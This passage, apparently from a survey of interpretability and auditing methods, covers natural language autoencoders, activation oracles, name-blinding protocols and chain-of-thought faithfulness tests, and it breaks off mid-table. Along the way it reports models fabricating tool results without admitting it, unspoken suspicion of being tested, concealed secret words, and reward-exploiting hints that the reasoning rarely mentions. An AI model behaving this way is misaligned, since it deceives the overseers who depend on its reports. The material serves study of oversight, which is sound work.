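In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes readings of new activations, and reinforcement learning makes readings that lead to good reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same readings to reduce its error. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

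The loss doesn't require a reading to be true or even legible, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers checked for such a code by paraphrasing the finished readings, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

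The method takes a lot of computation. The main training stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors. Each reading is about 500 tokens long, so reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. But Anthropic has already trained autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B that outsiders can use for free on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, as Lin and Chanin (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. They also fed sparse autoencoder features to a verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them, though they stress that this was not a scientific test.

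### Editing a reading to test it

A reading may describe something that is in the activation but has no effect on the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for an effect by changing the reading. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the reading already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the reading, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction to add to the model's activation at the line break:

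h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd.

Adding a "mouse" direction might just make the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment is more informative. A system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) contained a formula rewarding even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the readings so that even numbers led to a penalty. This produced odd answers much more often than a random direction of the same kind did. The edit contained no particular number for the model to repeat, which suggests the original reading had captured an assumption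 behind the choice. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### The language-switching case

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. In one conversation, a distressed user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Readings of the model's internal states described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian.

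The word "vodka" was not needed to trigger the Russian reply. The readings referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They then counted the languages named in the readings from five conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply began. Other foreign languages hardly appeared at all, so the readings did not simply contain foreign languages in general.

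The model seemed to settle on a language before the prompt gave any good reason for it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the supervised fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could better predict the answers by guessing each prompt's original language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

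The readings described an assumption about the user, and people had to work out what kind of data could have taught it to the model before they could find the faulty examples. Finding the examples makes the explanation much more likely, but the direct test would be to remove them and train again. Reading activations was still useful in practice, because a developer with an enormous training set has to know what to search for, and the readings gave people a good guess.

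The readings may not have been necessary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour in this case and three others from the same work to a Claude Opus model without naming the causes, and the model could guess the cause each time. Three of the four authors had also worked on natural language autoencoders. The result weakens the claim that the readings revealed something otherwise hidden, although an explanation that is easy to guess can still be hard to single out among many plausible ones.

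In another of these cases, a model relied more on its own calculation than on evidence in its input. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the readings, it had already worked out 491 while processing the question. An independent method that traces how sparse autoencoder features affect the output supported this account. Both numbers influenced the model's answer, but 491 had the stronger effect.

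Readings can also point to assumptions that the written answer omits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether any of the readings described the situation as a test. In 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations, at least one reading did so in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower these percentages. The percentages are useful mainly for comparison, because the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary. In one evaluation, the suspicion appeared less often in the readings than in the model's text.

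### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers specific questions about activations, such as whether the text expresses a positive opinion, whereas a verbalizer describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some activations came from conversations in which a system prompt told the assistant to adopt a certain personality, and the questions were about that prompt. Others came from texts in seven existing classification datasets, which supplied yes-or-no questions. For the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations, so any text could be used for training.

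The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation v. After an early layer, the software adds v to the oracle's own activation h at that token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers have comparable strength. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 processor-hours on H200s, while the main training stage of the autoencoder for the much smaller Gemma model took 576 processor-hours on H100s.

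An oracle trains on questions with known answers, so it can learn directly from its mistakes. But researchers can collect such answers only for certain kinds of question, and the oracle has to generalize from these to the hidden assumptions that researchers care about. Oracles can do this to some extent. In 21% of attempts, they identified a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

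An investigator also has to think of the right question. In the language-switching case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that few people would think to ask at the outset whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle's plausible "yes" may reflect the wording more than the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10%, though their narrow training set probably made this worse. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in several ways to address vague and invented answers, but the oracles became only marginally more capable.

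### Invented details

Readings from natural language autoencoders also contain false statements, and many of them are easy to check because they concern the text that the target model was processing. For a passage on Korean historical records, one reading mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that the passage did not name. Further training did not make such errors less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims in a sample of readings, and they recommend some rules for deciding which to trust:

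- Give more weight to general themes than to names, quotations and other details. The reading was right that the passage concerned Korean records.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the readings of neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims were more often true.
- Check claims about the input against the input.

They also deleted one claim at a time and reconstructed the activation from what remained. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

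The evidence for these rules comes from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The claims that matter most for hidden influences are about the model's internal state, such as "the model represents the user as a Russian speaker", and can't be checked this way. The rules may also hold for those claims, but the evidence doesn't show it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a deeper objection. A good reconstruction shows that a reading contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can do that too. The Korean example fits this argument because naming the wrong annals still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. In the deletion test, false claims related to the text's subject helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did.

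*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed the same kind of method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a reading separately instead of using the reconstruction score to judge the whole text.

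A high score doesn't even require a description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It explained 0.64 of the variance in activations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The score isn't strictly comparable with those for Claude, but it shows that merely copying part of the text can be enough to score well.

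Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce the errors directly by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Doing this throughout training made the readings vague, but doing it only for a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. The judge could score only claims it could check against the text or its likely continuations, so claims about the model's internal state were neither rewarded nor penalized.

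### Whether a reading adds anything to the input

Activations contain a great deal of information about the text that produced them, so a reader could recover that text and answer from its own general knowledge, without reporting anything the target model had added. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this using a method that activation oracles build on. They asked factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, the reader was right 64% of the time when given activations, and the same model was right equally often when given only the text. With Ministral 8B, another small model, accuracy was 68% with the text alone and 61% with activations.

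They then taught a target model about invented people whom the reader had never encountered. In one version, each person's details matched what their name suggested. A second version shuffled these details, and a third used fantasy names and attributes. The table shows how often each approach gave the right country of origin.

| Invented people | Reader with activations | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
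| Details fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| Details shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Fantasy names and details | 0% | 0% |

The reader did worse than 72% when the details no longer matched the names, apparently because it had been guessing a country from each name using associations from its own training. When Li and colleagues reversed the arrangement, so that the reader knew about the fantasy people and the target did not, the reader still supplied those people's favourite foods 45% of the time. This error is especially awkward for someone investigating hidden assumptions, because the reader's own assumptions appear in a report about another model.

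These experiments used small models and predate natural language autoencoders. Later work gives some reason to think readings depend on more than the input. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did arithmetic on activations, for example subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman". They gave the results to the verbalizers Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 80% and 87% of the readings named the word that completed the analogy, in this case "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% when they kept only analogies in which the added word alone never brought up the answer. No single input text had produced these combined activations, so the verbalizers could not have been summarizing one.

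Subtracting activations can also help separate the effects of different training stages. If a fine-tuned model and its original version process the same prompt, the difference between their activations reflects only what fine-tuning changed. The released verbalizers used such differences to recover the secret word from most models that had learned to conceal one. The most informative tokens came before the user's question, where the input contained no hint of the word. The method requires both versions of the model, and it can't reveal an assumption that both learned in pre-training.

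### Blind spots

A reader can also fail to report something that is in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without stating it. They then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. Oracles were worst at naming a model's secret word when they had been trained on a model with that same word, succeeding 35% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different word succeeded 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on the original Qwen model succeeded 94% of the time.

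A linear probe could still detect the secret word in an oracle's own activations, and undoing the fine-tuning in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. One plausible explanation is that the oracles learned to ignore the word's trace because it was in every training example and so did not help them tell one right answer from another.

If that is right, the problem could affect the assumptions that are hardest to notice, those a model brings to every conversation. An investigator can avoid it for assumptions from fine-tuning by using an oracle trained on the original model, but this doesn't work for assumptions from pre-training, because there is no earlier trained version without them. So far the evidence comes from one small model and five secret words, and the gap was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their word.

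### Tests on problems like those in an audit

Bazzani and Mossing designed three tests on Qwen3-8B to resemble the problems that auditors face. One tested whether readings could reveal the blogger's age group for 901 blog posts, the period of writing for 996 passages from old books, and the writer's first language for 849 English essays. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from readings of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore held information that the model could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model could find the information there.

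Another test used tasks that Qwen could not complete because a necessary tool was broken. In some, it made up a result without admitting it. The readings sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of readings from honest transcripts triggered a false alarm. The results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the method worked best.

The remaining test was about why Qwen gave a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. If it chose the marked option, the square might have misled it, or it might have made the same mistake anyway. Bazzani and Mossing checked which by removing the square and asking again, which gave them 438 cases of each kind. A judge model then tried to tell the two kinds apart using readings taken at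 the last square.

Scores on all the tests Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, scores for finding secret words kept rising, but scores for dating books fell even though the reconstructions kept improving. Training had apparently replaced some of the useful information with text that helped reconstruction more. They also built an improved version that draws on 28 layers and on earlier tokens. It did better on most tests, but not at detecting the misleading square, where longer training didn't help either. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

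Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result with a wider range of behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Claude could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of these tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' outputs nearly always included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when the change did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's readings described the feature as causing the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

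We would expect this if the connection lies in the weights, as in the nurse example, but it may be in the activations in a form that current tools miss. The experiment let the tools read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome Opus had to predict.

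## The third view: change the input and compare the answers

Most people who use a commercial chatbot don't have access to its training data or weights, but they can change the input and compare the answers. People who hold the third view think this is enough to measure how far an answer depends on the model's memory. They remove the part of the input that triggers the memory, often a name, and see whether the answer changes. For example, a model asked to compare companies by their accounts may favour the one that appeared most in its training data, but only if it can identify that company. The same method can reveal factors that a model's written reasoning leaves out.

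### The blinding protocol

Blinding means replacing the names in the input with codes, so that the model cannot use what it remembers about them. In April 2026 Cuccarese published a protocol for it, developed for a system that ranks genes as possible drug targets:

1. Find the columns of the data that identify the candidates, such as gene names or stock tickers.
2. Replace each name with a code such as "Gene_088", and keep the key.
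3. Look for other features that give a candidate away, and remove them or make them less precise.
4. Give the model two prompts that are identical except that one has the codes and the other has the real names.
5. Translate the codes back and compare the two rankings, counting how many candidates they share and how far each one moved.

Step 3 is the hardest. A company in the smartphone business with a market value of $3 trillion and a 30% operating margin is obviously Apple, even if a code replaces its name. Cuccarese suggests rescaling such figures, sorting them into broad bands or dropping the column. Some names also carry information that belongs in the analysis. A drug whose name ends in "-mab" is a monoclonal antibody, and a code would hide that from the model.

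Blinding doesn't remove bias in the data itself. Scientists have studied famous genes more, so a table that counts published links between genes and diseases would favour those genes even if codes replaced their names. Cuccarese left out such literature-based sources.

### Genes and stocks

Cuccarese tested the protocol with Claude on four types of cancer. The lists of the top 20 genes with and without names overlapped by 75 to 90% (mean 84%), so the names changed about three of the 20 genes. Both versions recovered the same targets of approved drugs.

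The model ranked KRAS, a gene often mutated in colorectal cancer, first when it was named and fifth when a code replaced its name. For the coded gene, the model based its justification on the pattern of mutations in the supplied data. For the named gene, it added that drugs against KRAS already exist, naming sotorasib and adagrasib. The data didn't mention these drugs, so this part of the justification must have come from training.

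In a second test, the model chose the 20 most attractive value investments from about 500 large American companies. It received figures on valuation, growth, profitability and dividends, and instructions to rank strictly by the data. Cuccarese rescaled all the figures because market value and sector together would have identified most of the largest companies. Over five runs with different random seeds, the lists made with tickers and with codes shared 12 to 14 companies, or 13 on average, so showing the tickers changed about seven of the 20 picks.

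Names should matter more when the evidence is weak. Suppose recognizing candidate A doubles the odds in its favour. If the data favour B by 10 to 1, the name reduces this to 5 to 1 and B still wins. If the data favour B by only 3 to 2, the name puts A ahead by 4 to 3. In a ranking, a small change in scores can reorder candidates that are nearly tied, but not those far apart. This may be why the stock lists changed more than the gene lists, if many companies look similarly cheap while a few genes stand out. But the two tests also differed in other ways, so they don't establish this explanation.

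### Allowing for chance

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different list each time. Attributing a change to the names requires knowing how much two lists from the same prompt would differ. Cuccarese ran each version only once per cancer, so the cancer results can't show this. The five stock runs show how much the overlap between a named and a coded list varies, not how much two lists from the same prompt differ. If two named lists typically shared only 14 companies, the names would account for roughly one of the seven changes.

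Cuccarese also argues that the bias was systematic, since the tickers ELV and CI moved up in four of five runs when names were shown, and CTRA moved down in three. This evidence is weak because a stock equally likely to move up or down would move up in at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, and down in at least three half the time. With about 27 companies on each pair of lists, several would show such patterns by chance.

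An investigator can run each version of the prompt several times and check whether a named list and a coded list overlap clearly less than two lists from the same version.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the rest of the study. It is a single-author preprint that tested only one company's models and gives two conflicting figures for KRAS's mutation rate. The justifications for KRAS are more convincing than the overlap figures, because chance variation would not put the names of two real drugs into the explanation for a coded gene.

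### Testing whether the codes hide anything

A model may be able to work out what the codes stand for. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in a simulated stock market. The trading models received only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, for 300 large Chinese companies. The data came in four versions, which combined real or coded tickers with real or coded dates.

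When one model could see stock tickers, it recommended buying more of a stock because it was a "defensive blue-chip", which it could not have inferred from the numbers. Given the same numbers with codes in place of tickers, it declined to trade in all 25 test cases. In a version where the model could look up market data with tools, hiding names and dates changed its stated reasons from brands to statistics, but hardly changed its median return (−2.11% with names and dates, −1.83% without).

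Zhu and colleagues then gave the fully coded data to ten models and asked them to identify the stock and date in 200 cases. The best model named the right stock 3.0% of the time and included it among five guesses 10.2% of the time, so even that model could rarely recognize a company from its price history alone.

News is much easier to recognize. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed company names, tickers, people, dates and price movements from news about S&P 500 companies. They then asked models to match each of 400 texts to one of four companies from the same sector and of similar size. Commercial models chose correctly 62 to 74% of the time, and a small open model 32%. Guessing based only on how often each company was in the news would have been right 28% of the time. Choosing among four companies is much easier than naming one of 300, so these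 percentages aren't comparable with those for the Chinese stocks. They still show that models can often identify a company without its name, from details such as a drug approval or a count of stores.

A model can recognize a company without remembering what its shares did next. When Dehkordi and colleagues put the names back, the model that recognized the most companies did not forecast any better. Perhaps it didn't use its memory of the companies, or perhaps it had already recognized most of them despite the codes and gained nothing from the names. When codes fail to hide the companies, the answers with and without names become more alike, which can mask the dependence the test should measure. A finding of "no difference" is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored its memory, unless a test like Zhu and colleagues' shows that the codes worked.

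Telling the model not to look ahead is no substitute for changing the input and comparing the answers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites experiments in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and neither masking nor instructions to respect a cut-off date prevented this.

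*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes the more drastic remedy of replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders, both throughout the pre-training text and in every later question. The model never learns facts about the people, places and events named, so it can't recall them. But this method produces a different model, so it can't show how much an existing chatbot relied on such facts.

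### Dependence is not error

A difference between the named and coded answers shows that the name mattered, but not which answer is better. Drugs against KRAS exist, and someone choosing a drug target would want to know that. The recovery of approved targets doesn't show which answer is better either, because it is weak evidence about new candidates, for which nobody yet knows the right ranking.

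Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that replacing names and numbers in a text made GPT-4o mini's answers worse in one task. The model read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimated the chance that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. All the transcripts in the main test dated from after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. Its estimates still predicted downgrades better when it read the original transcripts than when it read the altered ones.

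Their explanation is that a name helps a reader interpret the rest of the text. An announcement of 10,000 job cuts suggests trouble at a struggling retailer but cost control at a profitable technology company. Once codes replace both the company and the number, the two announcements become identical. Wu and colleagues traced the loss to two effects. When the text was coded, the model sometimes cited a different passage as evidence, and sometimes cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. The second effect accounted for about 59% of the loss.

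The coding removed financial figures as well as names, so some of the evidence in the text was lost too. When the researchers restored one kind of detail at a time, numbers and the names of companies and executives helped most. Measuring memory alone requires leaving the numbers in, as Cuccarese did, but this increases the risk that they reveal the identities.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) replaced names with codes in eleven standard tests and compared five older models' scores on both versions. Most scores fell. On RGB, which tests answering questions from supplied documents, every model lost at least 22 percentage points. Because the documents are supposed to contain the answers, the whole drop is unlikely to come from models being unable to use what they remembered about the names. The codes probably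 also made the documents harder to use. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, no model did worse with codes and some did better, possibly because the names had prompted false associations.

Giving each name its own code worked much better than blanking out every name, because the model could still tell people apart. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no clear difference. The name-detection software caught about 91% of names, so automatic blinding can leave some in place.

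### Tasks with one right answer

In some tasks the input fully determines the answer, and then reliance on a prior can be a plain mistake. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied three such tasks with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3:

- Counting: say how many letters there are in a row of identical letters.
- Shift cipher: decode a word in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet.
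- Acronyms: join the first letters of a list of words, so that "Counter Affairs Trigram" gives "CAT".

All three showed a preference for common answers. The model counted well when the right number was a multiple of ten, but scored 0% for most other lengths. In one cipher problem, it decoded each letter correctly, spelling out i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield", a likelier word.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge. They also tried fine-tuning a single layer on examples of each task. None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so the model could not have memorized them.

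| Task | Original accuracy | With the added sentence | One layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about how to count letters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could already do much of the task and that the prior had led it to wrong answers. The sentence might also have made the model work more carefully in general, and trying a different but equally encouraging sentence would help test that. The fine-tuning results are better evidence for their account. Accuracy rose much less on two tasks where no answer is especially common, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing a letter a given number of times. After fine-tuning on counting, the model no longer did best at multiples of ten and instead made errors more often as the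 rows got longer.

To find where the prior acted, the researchers first measured it by giving the model the cipher prompt without the coded word and asking it to guess. This showed how the model ranked the possible answers with no evidence. They then gave it the real problems and examined its layers with a "logit lens", which takes an earlier layer's activations and applies the model's final step to turn them into scores for each token. If a layer's scores rank the possible answers much as the guesses did, the prior is visible in that layer.

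In most layers, the ranking correlated with the prior either on every question or on none, so the prior seems to enter at particular points in the network. Fine-tuning a single early layer counteracted most of its effect. On counting, this worked much better than fine-tuning the whole model, which reached only 37.5%.

Even so, the prior was not easy to remove. The team tried two directions in activation space that other researchers had linked to priors. Steering along one lowered accuracy on both counting and acronyms. Removing the other raised counting accuracy to about 20% but cut acronym accuracy to about 7%. All these results come from one fairly small model, and the layers involved may differ in others.

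### When a document contradicts memory

Conflicts between a document the user supplies and what the model learned in training are more common than puzzles with a single answer fixed by the input. The usual experiment, which *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes for programming questions, has three steps. Researchers first ask the question alone to get the answer the model gives from training. They then write a text that contradicts this answer and ask again with the text in the prompt. Finally, they record whether the new answer matches the text, the original answer or neither.

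Early results seemed to conflict. In one experiment, models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while in another they followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how the documents were made. The first team had swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that no longer fit. The second had used fluent passages written to support the false claim.

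Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, with one false sentence as the document. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also specified which source to trust. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

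| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. Claude accepted the same sentence every time or hardly ever, depending on which source the prompt favoured. Instructions worked much better here than in the experiments on recalling economic data, perhaps because the document contained another answer to copy. A model asked to forecast a past event has no such alternative in its prompt.

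Well-known facts were harder to override in Claude and Llama. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about popular ones. Llama's figures were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's rate barely differed between the two groups.

High rates of following the document don't always mean that it overrode what a model had learned. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so there was often no correct answer to override. DeepSeek's low figure after giving its own answer is also partly misleading, because a quarter of its replies in that condition chose neither answer. The study is another single-author preprint, and its documents were artificial. Some were absurd enough that a model could reasonably reject them, such as one claiming that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was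 the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested more models, 31 in all, but only open ones and none of the leading commercial ones. For example, they told the models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer, partly because small models often hadn't memorized the fact. Later tuning had no consistent effect. Over six kinds of fact, it lowered the rate of remembered answers by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 points in Ministral's Instruct models.

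The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. In one 14-billion-weight model, replacing a plain question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the document more often, by a median of 19 points. Putting an irrelevant paragraph on plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate at which one small model followed the claim from 29% to 93%, but the same kind of paragraph had the opposite effect in several newer models.

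It is also hard to predict which facts a model will keep answering from memory when a document contradicts them. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, 17 of the 31 models relied on memory more for frequently mentioned countries, but the largest model did not. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models keep their remembered answers more consistently for facts that change over time or are disputed than for popular facts. This is a problem because users most need a model to follow an up-to-date document when the facts change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by how often editors revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but those questions were mostly about films and books, whose details seldom change.

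A measurement of how much a model relies on memory therefore applies to a particular prompt, and blinding has the same problem. Replacing "KRAS" with "Gene_088" removes a name but also changes the wording, which can by itself shift how much the model relies on the document or on memory. One check is to try rewordings that keep the names and the meaning, and see how much the answers change. If they change as much as they did with the codes, the names may not be responsible.

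## The fourth view: rely on the model's written reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than comparing its answers to altered inputs, which takes several runs of each version and a guess about which feature to alter. Many models now write long reasoning before they answer, in ordinary language, so people can follow it without the weights, the training data or a tool for interpreting activations. The reasoning can also reveal an influence that nobody thought to test, as when Claude justified its top ranking of KRAS by citing drugs that were not in the data it received.

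Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input for the next step and for the answer, so reasoning written before the answer can affect it, unlike comments written afterward. The best argument for relying on this reasoning is that, on hard tasks, the answer does depend on it.

### Planting errors in the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by planting errors in a small model's reasoning. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in three or more steps, altered one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for example) and deleted everything after it. The model then had to continue from the altered step. If it still reached the right answer, that step had not determined the result. The table shows how often Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer instead.

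| Test | Accuracy on the original questions | Wrong answer after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors were altered numbers in the school arithmetic problems and false statements in the other two tests, so the kind of error might have explained the trend. Jia and Mu checked this by swapping the two kinds. False statements in the school problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in harder arithmetic led to them 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered more than the kind of error. An 8-billion-weight Llama model also followed errors least often on the school problems and most often on BIG-Bench Hard.

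The exact size of the effect is less certain. Two people checked a random sample and put the BIG-Bench Hard figure at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. That was still higher than their figures for the exam questions (15%) and the school problems (0%).

The only model in the study trained specifically for reasoning, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, followed planted errors much less often and did not show the same steady trend. It may have noticed the errors and corrected them in writing, in which case the written reasoning still influenced its answers, or it may have ignored the text. Jia and Mu's labels can't be used to determine which, because rewording the instructions to the model that assigned them moved the share of Gemma's recoveries that counted as silent from 4% to 89%.

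These experiments support the claim that a step in the reasoning can change the answer to a hard question, but they don't show that the reasoning lists everything else that changed it. A model may also be able to apply an assumption such as "nurses are women" without writing any steps, so many hidden assumptions may affect answers to easy questions, where the written reasoning has the least effect.

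The content of the written reasoning may not account for all of its benefit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The extra tokens seem to give a model room for more computation, whatever their content.

### The hint test

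An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names the factors that in fact produced the answer. Measuring this requires a case in which researchers already know one of the factors, so they supply it themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
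4. Check how many of those cases acknowledge the hint in the reasoning.

The share in step 4 is the faithfulness rate. A model that follows every hint can still score 100% if it says in its reasoning that it used them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever option the model had picked.

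Those older models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further reinforcement learning raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

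### Twelve open models and two graders

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests several causes: his hints were blunter, the model may have changed since, and his grader used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

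The rate depends heavily on the definition. Young tried a second grader that accepted any reasoning containing certain phrases, such as a statement that the professor believes something, and passed the rest to a panel of three other models. This grader gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases.

| What the hint said | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
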